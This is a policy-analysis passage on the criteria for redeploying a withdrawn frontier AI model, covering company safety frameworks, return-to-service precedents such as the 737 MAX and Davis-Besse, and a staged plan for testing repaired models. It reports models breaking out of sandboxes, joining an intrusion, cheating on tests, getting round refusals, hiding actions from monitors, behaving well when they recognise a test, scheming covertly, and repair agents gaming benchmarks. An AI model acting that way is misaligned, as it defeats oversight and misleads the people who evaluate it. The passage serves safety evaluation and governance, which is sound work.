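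That rule set out a trigger, a fallback and a condition for return in a few lines. But the trigger was a dangerous ability, so the rule would not have applied to a model that misbehaved while its safeguards met the required standard.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and the February 2026 version changed it substantially. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the rewrite accepted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some readers, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Version 3.4, which took effect in July as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), consists mainly of recommendations for the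 industry, a safety roadmap, and rules for writing risk reports and having outsiders review them. None of its section headings concerns withdrawing a model or bringing one back. One recent change could still help, because it gives Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

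OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, commits the company not to deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. It describes levels of capability in some detail but puts no number on acceptable risk, and it calls most of its levels for loss of control exploratory. After an incident, OpenAI will look for the root cause and work on longer-term fixes. It "may" also hold a retrospective and "may" consult outside experts. The framework gives no criteria for withdrawing a released model or for returning one to use.

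Two parts of the framework could still be a starting point for the bar. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that reasoning. If it published those conditions, they could work as triggers for withdrawal. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. The same rule would suit a repaired model well. If the developer can't rule out that the fault remains, it should act as though it does.

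OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* keeps the decision inside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Those conditions are sensible, but a competitor's behaviour can still lower the bar for a model that has failed.

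OpenAI started rewriting this framework after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. That is close to a condition for a restart, though OpenAI was still working on the framework that would make it a rule. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. It also said that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model, under its safety standards. OpenAI's practice has clearly become stricter, but it is much less clear what a withdrawn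 model would have to show to pass those reviews.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by METR, requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is low enough, and an internal governance body must accept it. If DeepMind later makes a material change to the argument, the same body reviews it again. A failure would presumably force such a change, so this procedure could handle a model's return with little alteration. But the standard is again "acceptable" risk, and DeepMind leaves the governance body to decide what that means.

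This vagueness extends well beyond three companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. A company that hasn't said what would make it pause a model's development is unlikely to have said what would make it withdraw the model from customers. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and several of the frameworks have changed since.

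Another problem is that companies often revise their frameworks without clearly disclosing what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of the revision identified the material changes. For 64% of these changes, readers couldn't learn from the company's account which commitment, or class of commitments, had changed and in which direction. The accounts didn't mention 30% of the material changes even in general terms.

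| Revision | Material changes | Not identified (strict) | Not mentioned at all (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 44 | 12 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 58 | 27 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 24 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 24 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 13 | 3 |

Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict standard, companies did not identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. In one revision, Google DeepMind dropped the example "2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research, while its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

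Zhu doesn't claim that companies hid anything on purpose. The people who write the summaries may just be more interested in what they have added. One weakness of the study is that only language models independently checked the coding. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but the main results held up when different models did the coding.

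Even the lenient figure is a problem for re-deployment. A developer could withdraw a model under one version of its framework and return it months later under a weaker one, and few people outside would notice. The simplest protection is for the developer to publish the criteria for return on the day it withdraws the model, and to list and explain any later changes separately. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its framework, though not of the large one from version 2.2 to 3.0, so the work can't be prohibitive.

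### Objections to a high bar

The most serious worry is that a high bar gives companies a reason to hide failures, or not to look for them, because admitting one can take a company's best model out of service for months. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that meeting the bar would cost $500 million in lost business, and that outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering a hidden failure. Hiding it is then cheaper unless the penalty, on top of the lost business, exceeds $4.5 billion. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, as Stelling and colleagues note.

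Lowering the bar would weaken this incentive, but only by letting more dangerous models back into use. Raising the chance of discovery makes more sense. If outsiders had a 50% chance of finding the hidden failure, a penalty of $500 million would be enough. According to ITPro, OpenAI has agreed to give four outside groups access to internal material that can include its monitoring systems and training data, and such arrangements should help. A company that finds and discloses its own failure should also get a much smaller fine than one that outsiders caught, but it should face the same technical bar because the model is equally dangerous.

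A developer might reply, with some justification, that its failed model is now the best-studied model in the world. Investigators have gone through its transcripts and engineers know its weak points, while a new model could have faults nobody has found. If the investigation really explained the failure, the developer could reasonably start from a lower chance that the fault remains, perhaps 20% instead of 50%. If the model then passed the test that misses 10% of faults, that chance would fall to about 2.4%. This is much lower than the 9% that results from starting at 50%, but still almost five times the figure for the new model.

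More study can also turn up more faults. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. If repairing a model involved retraining it, some of the earlier study no longer applies, because it describes the old weights.

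A company that can't bring back its repaired model may rush out a new one that nobody has investigated and that could be worse. If the new model shares the failed one's training, it shouldn't get the benefit of a 5% starting chance. It should have to meet the failed model's standard until the developer can show that it doesn't share the cause of the failure. Otherwise the company could avoid the bar just by renaming its next model. An older model with a long record of ordinary use will often be a safer stopgap than either the repaired model or a new one, as long as it wasn't trained in the same way.

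Some customers will switch to a competitor whose safeguards may be weaker, and one developer can't fix that alone. OpenAI has said that its pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It has proposed common standards so that more careful companies aren't put at a disadvantage. I think this argument supports common standards but is a poor reason to return a model that might still be dangerous, since the customers who leave face the competitor's risk whether or not the first company adds its own.

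Finally, delay costs money and may lead to more deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to bring enormous benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction. Anthropic, which he runs, has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that he called this delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Safeguards also have running costs. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring increases its use of computing power by about 20%.

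These costs belong in the calculation, but they are often smaller than they sound. If a model brings $2 billion in benefits a year, six weeks without it costs about $230 million. That delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of a possible $1 trillion loss by more than 0.023 percentage points, or about one in 4,300. Amodei also argues that developers can change the risk of disaster by how they build and test, so it isn't fixed like the odds in a dice roll. Spending time on a repair is one way to change it. During OpenAI's autumn pause, teams of its own agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

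The calculation changes if hospitals already rely on the model and cannot replace it. The developer should then count the patients harmed by the delay, and it might be right to restore that one use under close supervision while everything else stays off. The calculation also changes once further testing stops producing new findings. If another six weeks would hardly change the estimate, the developer has to decide on the evidence it has, and if that evidence falls short of the bar, the model should stay out of use.

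## What aviation, nuclear power, medicine and driverless cars require before return to service

Older industries have often had to decide whether a product that killed people, or nearly did, could go back into use. Five well-known cases involve an airliner, a reactor, a spacecraft, a pair of drugs and a fleet of driverless cars. The useful questions in each case are who stopped the product, what its maker had to show, who checked the evidence, and how the case ended.

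| Product | Who stopped it | What the maker had to show | Who checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Aviation regulators, March 2019 | Safe flight software and wiring, better pilot training | US and foreign regulators, plus an independent board | Cleared in the US in November 2020, in Europe in January 2021 |
| Davis-Besse reactor | Its operator, during a planned shutdown; the regulator then barred a restart, March 2002 | A sound reactor lid, working safety equipment, a changed safety culture | A special panel of the US nuclear regulator | Restarted in March 2004 |
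| Space Shuttle | NASA, February 2003 | Completion of 15 recommendations | An outside group with no veto | Flew in July 2005, retired in 2011 |
| Tysabri | Its makers, February 2005 | A measured risk and controlled distribution | The US drug regulator and its advisers | Returned in 2006 |
| Vioxx | Its maker, September 2004 | Benefits that outweighed the risk to the heart | The US drug regulator's advisers, who narrowly favoured allowing it | Never returned |
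| Cruise robotaxis | California's vehicle regulator, October 2023 | Safe behaviour after a crash, and honest reporting | State and federal regulators | Limited driving in 2024, then closure |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. The engines make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in a few unusual manoeuvres, such as flying close to a stall. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which moves the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

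A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights a wrong reading from one sensor set off MCAS. Each time the pilots corrected the stabilizer and released the switch, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later.

After the first Boeing 737 Max crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots which procedure to follow and let the aircraft keep flying. The agency's risk analysis of 3 December 2018 predicted more deaths, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The FAA said it had used the analysis to confirm that warning pilots was the right step. The second crash came three months after the analysis. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did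 so on 12 March. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, followed on 13 March, once satellite data and wreckage pointed to a link between the crashes.

Boeing then had to fix seven safety issues, which the FAA (2020) lists with the repair for each. MCAS now compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle gets too high, and it must stop while the pilots can still overcome it with the control column. Boeing also made the warning that the sensors disagree work on every MAX, wrote or revised eight checklists, and added a monitor that stops false stabilizer commands from the flight computers.

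Boeing's first proposal focused on when MCAS switches on and resets, and did not include that monitor. Simulator tests showed that a fault in a flight computer's processor or memory could also be catastrophic. The regulators' review also found that damage to one bundle of wires could move the stabilizer without a command, so Boeing had to separate the wires. If the FAA had accepted a repair to MCAS alone, either of these faults could still have caused a similar crash.

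The FAA, which had delegated much of the original certification to Boeing employees, asked NASA and aviation authorities from nine other jurisdictions to examine what had gone wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. It also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who were certifying the aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and warned that a complex system can meet every rule and still be unsafe, because the rules can't anticipate every interaction.

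The FAA appointed a separate board of experts to inform its decision on return to service, which was not the purpose of that review. None of the experts had worked on the original certification, and some came from NASA and other government bodies. FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) lists 11 items that the board wanted closed before the aircraft flew again and eight that could wait. This division is useful for any product because it keeps reviewers from delaying a return over optional improvements or postponing essential repairs.

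The FAA also took back responsibility for every approval connected with the MCAS changes. More than 40 of its staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review. They did only about 50 hours of flight and simulator tests themselves, but analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's testing. The FAA's independence therefore lay mostly in choosing what to require and checking the results.

### Europe's separate conditions, and what came after

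EASA didn't accept the FAA's conclusion as its own. It complained in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) that nobody had properly drawn its attention to MCAS when it first approved the aircraft. When EASA (2020) published its proposed conditions for the return, it said that about 20 of its experts had worked on it for some 20 months.

EASA also looked for weaknesses like MCAS's elsewhere in the flight controls. When its pilots flew a set of failures in a simulator, some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. The agency found no unsafe condition in those tests, but it found that Boeing had paid too little attention to how crews behave. It banned a type of high-precision approach because Boeing had not suitably tested it with failed sensors. It also assumed that pilots need one second to recognise certain autopilot failures, rather than the half second allowed in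 the original approval. Each aircraft had to make a flight without passengers before returning to service. EASA cleared the MAX on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA.

Some conditions lasted long after the 737 MAX returned to service. The FAA inspected each newly built MAX itself instead of letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificates, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). It gave Boeing back part of that authority in September 2025 and the rest in July 2026 (FAA, 2026), more than five years after the aircraft's return.

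EASA also got Boeing to promise a better system for measuring the aircraft's angle, first in its next model, the MAX 10, and then in aircraft already in service. The US deadlines for such changes run from the MAX 10's approval (Federal Register, 2025), which the FAA gave only in October 2026, after years of delay. The deadline for existing aircraft is now October 2029, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. A safety improvement agreed in January 2021 may therefore take almost nine years to reach the last aircraft. When regulators let a company finish a repair after return to service, they should set a fixed deadline so that a delay to another product cannot postpone it.

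The return process was also narrow in scope, and even a perfect MCAS repair would not fix a badly assembled aircraft. In 2024 a panel came off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, which raised new questions about Boeing's manufacturing, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

Boeing had a financial incentive from early on to avoid simulator training for MAX pilots. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report*, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not switch freely between the old 737 and the MAX. Simulator training could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under that contract. Notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting include a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". In *After 18-Month Investigation,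 Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee's majority staff also blamed the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". When the MAX returned, the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

### The Davis-Besse reactor

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had a near miss. In March 2002, workers found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the high-pressure cooling water.

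The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had suspected cracks in plants of this type and had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of 2001. It then let the operator, FirstEnergy, run the plant until mid-February. The commission's inspector general later concluded that the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced this decision.

After the discovery, the commission barred FirstEnergy from restarting the reactor without its approval. It also put the plant under a special procedure for reactors with serious performance problems, in which a panel of NRC staff draws up a restart checklist and inspects the work. FirstEnergy replaced the damaged lid with an unused one from an abandoned plant in Michigan. This took less time than the rest of the checklist, which covered other safety equipment, how staff reported and fixed problems, and the company's safety culture. In December 2003 inspectors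 found that the plant's operators still weren't ready. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004 and required outside assessments every year for five years.

The panel was right to examine more than the lid, because boric acid deposits had been visible for years and the people who had overlooked them could do so again on a new lid. Replacing the lid didn't end the problem permanently, but a planned inspection in 2010 found cracks in the new lid's nozzles before they caused comparable damage.

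### The Space Shuttle

NASA ran the Space Shuttle programme, built its own safety case and decided when to fly. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Investigators fired a block of foam at a wing panel, and the large hole it made left little doubt about the cause. Foam had come loose on earlier flights too, and NASA gradually came to regard it as a maintenance problem.

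The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next flight. An outside task group, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, judged that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15. The other three, which addressed the most direct dangers, called for preventing the tank from shedding debris, strengthening the orbiter's heat protection, and being able to inspect and repair that protection in space. NASA considered the remaining risk acceptable and launched Discovery on 26 July 2005.

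A large piece of foam came off the tank during that launch. It missed the orbiter, and the crew returned safely, but NASA suspended flights until July 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the 2006 launch. The administrator overruled them, partly because a crew with a damaged orbiter could have taken shelter in the International Space Station.

NASA flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing another crew, and retired the Shuttle in 2011. Twenty-two safe flights can't rule out a loss rate as high as one in ten, so this record doesn't show that the 2005 decision was right. The task group had correctly identified the foam as unfinished work, but it could only advise, and an outside reviewer's disagreement is of limited use when the organisation under review can launch anyway.

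### Tysabri and Vioxx

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, in November 2004. Its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales three months later because two patients in trials had developed PML, a rare viral brain infection that often kills or disables. Investigators soon identified a third case. Doctors then examined more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and found no more cases. They estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment, with a plausible range from one in 5,000 to about one in 360.

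The FDA let Tysabri return in June 2006, after its outside advisers unanimously recommended it. The drug had not changed, but only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could now handle it, and every patient had to enrol in the programme and learn about the risk. Staff checked patients for symptoms before each dose and followed them up at set intervals. Patients were generally not to take it with other drugs that suppress the immune system.

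By early 2012, doctors had confirmed 212 cases of PML among roughly 100,000 Tysabri patients, and about a fifth of those cases had been fatal. The rate was about twice the first estimate, though still within its range. The close monitoring also helped researchers learn which patients were most at risk, and a blood test now helps doctors identify them. No realistic trial before the drug's return could have found all this, but people died while researchers were learning it. The FDA had accepted that risk because Tysabri prevented many relapses of a disabling disease and many patients had few good alternatives.

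Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among those on a placebo. A trial reported in 2000 had found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck had suggested that naproxen protected the heart. In February 2005 the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could be sold again. Merck never brought it back, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

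Most patients could take another painkiller, so Vioxx's benefits justified less risk. Vioxx would also have been harder to monitor. PML is so rare that almost every case among Tysabri patients could be attributed to the drug, but heart attacks are common, and a doctor can't tell which ones a painkiller caused. For the same reason, it would be easier to detect the harm from an AI model that occasionally broke into a power station than from one that slightly increased the number of ordinary software faults.

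### Cruise's driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It called the cars unsafe for public use and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The department said the video Cruise first showed it ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise denied this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection and had not described the dragging aloud. The firm blamed bad leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators. In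 November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report on the crash.

The technical repair took about five weeks. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that the cars would stay where they were after a similar collision. In 2024 it returned to the roads in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with people behind the wheel. But it had not resumed driverless rides in California when General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

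The Cruise case shows why candour should be a condition for return to service. Regulators get most of their evidence from the company itself, so a false account of the failure makes its account of the repair harder to trust. Losing its permits made Cruise's wait to return longer and more expensive, but dishonesty does not fully explain why the business closed, since robotaxis were already expensive and General Motors had other uses for the money.

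### What separated return from retirement

Investigators could explain how each product that returned to service had failed, whether through a faulty sensor, boric acid, foam or a virus. Without that explanation, regulators couldn't have known which repairs to require. But an explanation wasn't enough on its own, since Cruise also understood its failure and did not return to service.

A testable repair matters almost as much. Pilots can use a simulator to test how MCAS responds to a false reading, and the NRC could inspect a reactor lid. NASA was much less able to show that its tank would stop shedding foam, and the tank shed foam again on the next flight. Tysabri's makers repaired the system around the drug, much as an AI developer can narrow a model's permissions.

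An authority independent of the company decided whether the MAX, Davis-Besse and Tysabri could return to service. In two of these cases, that independence was weak at first. The FAA had delegated too much to Boeing, and the NRC had given FirstEnergy extra time. Both regulators changed how they worked as part of the fix. Foreign regulators were a further safeguard in the MAX case, because they could ban the plane from their own airspace whatever the FAA decided.

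The remaining risk also has to be worth taking. Vioxx and the Cruise robotaxis could both have had a way to return, but their owners decided that the gain did not justify the cost. A company can judge this differently from society. Boeing had a strong reason to want the MAX back in service because it had thousands of aircraft to sell, but that didn't make the aircraft any safer.

Six famous products can't establish a general rule, and people remember these cases partly because they were unusual. They do suggest that a developer missing one of the four conditions should have to explain what takes its place. NASA, for example, relied on inspection in orbit and shelter in the space station, which offered a crew some protection if the repair failed, though not against every kind of damage.

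### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Boeing's engineers could trace a false sensor reading through the software to the movement of the tail, then change the rule and calculate what the aircraft would do next. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a large language model, because researchers can't generally predict from its weights what it will do in a new situation. Repairs are also harder to isolate. Replacing a reactor lid doesn't affect the turbines, but retraining a model to fix one fault may change unrelated behaviour, because the model uses many of the same weights for other tasks.

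Aircraft have long service records as well. The FAA's independent board let eight improvements wait partly because they mostly concerned features shared with earlier 737s, which had flown more than 190 million hours without MCAS. AI developers often replace a model within a year, and each new model may behave differently from the last, so they rarely have a comparable record to rely on.

Drugs are a closer match, since nobody can work out all of a drug's effects from its chemical structure either. Doctors learn about them by giving the drug to people and recording what happens. But unlike a drug, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, though engineers had programmed them to cut their emissions during official tests. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The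 equivalent for a withdrawn AI model would be to monitor it in real use, but its developer has stopped that use.

AI models are also harder to contain because they can be copied. Every airliner has a registration number, and the Tysabri programme recorded who received the drug, but anyone with access to a model's weights can duplicate the file. OpenAI overlooked one version of its research model when it shut down the rest in July 2026, even though it controlled all of them. If someone steals a model's weights or the developer has published them, no regulator can shut down every copy.

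Copies of a model can also fail together. The FAA had more than four months to act between the two MAX crashes, although it didn't use that time well. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within days. If a regulator waits for a second failure before stopping a model, hundreds of copies might already have repeated the first.

Copying does make updates faster. Airlines have until October 2029 to finish updating the MAX, while a developer that runs a model only on its own servers can change a filter or withdraw a permission for every user within hours, though a bad update would reach them just as quickly.

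## Testing and red-teaming the repaired model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can send a repair to every user within hours, so it has to find out beforehand whether the repair works. Testers first need to check whether the failure still occurs in the conditions that produced it, which a few hundred runs can often establish. They also need to check whether the tendency behind the failure is gone, which takes several kinds of test and will still leave some doubt.

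The cheapest tests come first, and a bad result in any of them sends the model back for more work.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the failure in the unrepaired model | The testers have found the right conditions and have a rate to compare with | How often the model fails elsewhere |
| 2. Repeat the same conditions after the repair | The repair works in those conditions | Whether the model learned to avoid only that situation |
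| 3. Run scenarios the repair team has never seen | The repair carries over to similar situations | Situations that nobody thought of |
| 4. Switch off the outer safeguards | The weights have changed, as well as the filters around them | Whether the tendency is gone or only suppressed |
| 5. Retrain a copy lightly on other work | Ordinary updates are unlikely to undo the repair | Heavier or hostile retraining |
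| 6. Inspect the model's internal activity | Good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising a test | Tendencies that researchers can't yet detect |
| 7. Let a red team attack the system | Skilled people failed to break it with a stated amount of effort | What more time or other people would find |

### The failure rate before and after the repair

Testers first run the unrepaired model in a sealed environment that recreates the conditions of the incident, with imitations of any outside systems the model attacked, and count how often the failure happens. If the unrepaired model doesn't fail there, a clean result from the repaired model isn't evidence that the repair worked.

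Some misbehaviour is common enough to measure directly. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that every model it tried sometimes cheated on its hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of the tests. Break-ins at real organisations are much rarer. Anthropic's first search found them in about one in 23,500 test runs, so testers have to choose conditions that provoke them.

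After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's engineers took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, attacked the planted service in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, never did. A trap like this, known as a honeypot, makes a drop easy to see because the starting rate is so high. But the 55.4% isn't an estimate of how often Sol would make such an attack in ordinary work.

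Suppose testers run a failed model 100 times and it breaks out 30 times. They repair it and run it 100 more times in the same conditions, and it never breaks out. The 95% range for the true breakout rate before the repair is about 21% to 40%. By the rule of three, the true rate afterwards is probably below 3%. If the rate were still 30%, the chance of 100 clean runs would be 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 quadrillion, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

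The developer can claim that the repair cut the failure rate in these conditions by a factor of about seven or more, from at least 21% to at most 3%. It can't claim that the model no longer breaks out, because a 3% rate would still mean 300 break-outs in 10,000 runs.

Even the 3% upper limit assumes that the 100 runs are independent. If the testers wrote 20 scenarios and ran each one five times, the five runs of a scenario would probably have similar results. In the worst case, the 100 runs provide only as much evidence as 20 independent runs, and the upper limit rises to about 14%.

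The limit also rises if the model recognised some of the 100 runs as tests and behaved well for that reason. If it recognised half of them, only 50 runs count and the limit is about 6%. If it recognised 90, the limit is about 26%, which is within the range for the unrepaired model, so the 100 clean runs would be very little evidence that the repair had worked.

### Scenarios the repair team has never seen

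A repaired model can pass the original test because it has learned to avoid only that one situation. Someone outside the repair team needs to write new scenarios that offer the same temptation in other settings, and keep them secret until the repair is finished. For a model that broke out of a hacking test, these might include an accounting task with a locked file, or a message from another agent offering a password. If the repair team sees the results and adjusts the model, the next round needs new scenarios, because the model may now be fitted to the old ones.

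An Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), supports this approach. The researchers had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten known kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. For each kind, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests), while the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. In all ten cases, the model repaired with the agents' top-ranked method scored better on the hidden benchmark than the unrepaired model. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

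Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to pursue, so it was no longer a completely fresh test of the methods they chose. Their final check used Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays out a situation to see how another behaves, and the repairs did well there too. A developer choosing between several repairs should likewise keep two sets of hidden scenarios, one for choosing and one for the final test.

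The researchers also confirmed cheating by the agents doing the repairs in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope that random variation would raise its score. A human team under pressure to bring back a valuable model could do the same, so the evaluators need to log every submission.

These repairs worked on failures that someone had already described and built tests for, but the failures of July 2026 had no benchmark until after they happened. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research is harder to check than such repairs, and that automating it could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident.

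A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, shows how much the measured benefit of a repair can depend on the test. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then tested the models for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The tests used more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built independently using different methods.

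Training to reduce scheming cut covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), but rare, serious failures remained. In a separate test based on realistic ChatGPT conversations, the same training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns against comparing the two results directly because it measured them differently, and it doesn't fully understand why the second improvement was smaller. Even so, a developer that reported only the roughly thirtyfold reduction would give a misleading picture of its repair.

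OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show a similar pattern. Astra is a new model, not a repaired version of Sol, but a developer would make the same kind of comparison before and after a repair. All the figures come from the system card.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted service in hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
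| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Seriously misbehaved in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that OpenAI has been training away one failure at a time without fixing the underlying problem, and that the pattern is difficult to explain in any other way. OpenAI would reply that it built no training tasks to target the honeypot and wrote the reviewer and barrier tests after Astra's training had finished. The post also claims that minor misbehaviour was almost as common in Astra as in Sol, but the system card reports it in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol.

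The critic overstates the case, but the results of the two tests do differ. Astra performed perfectly in the test most like the Hugging Face intrusion and about twice as well as Sol in replayed everyday work. A developer planning to redeploy a model should assume that the improvement in ordinary use will be closer to twofold.

### Testing with the outer safeguards off

If a filter blocks the model's harmful actions, it may also hide from testers that the model still attempts them. Testers therefore need to run the model again in a simulation, with the filters and monitors that can block it switched off. This is the most direct way to learn whether the model's tendency to attempt harmful actions has weakened.

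AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in this way before its release, using simulated hacking tests (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). In most scenarios, the model began with a summary of earlier work in which every attempt had failed. The instructions put certain networks in scope, and the internet seemed to have been left connected by accident. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the outside world. The researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios five times.

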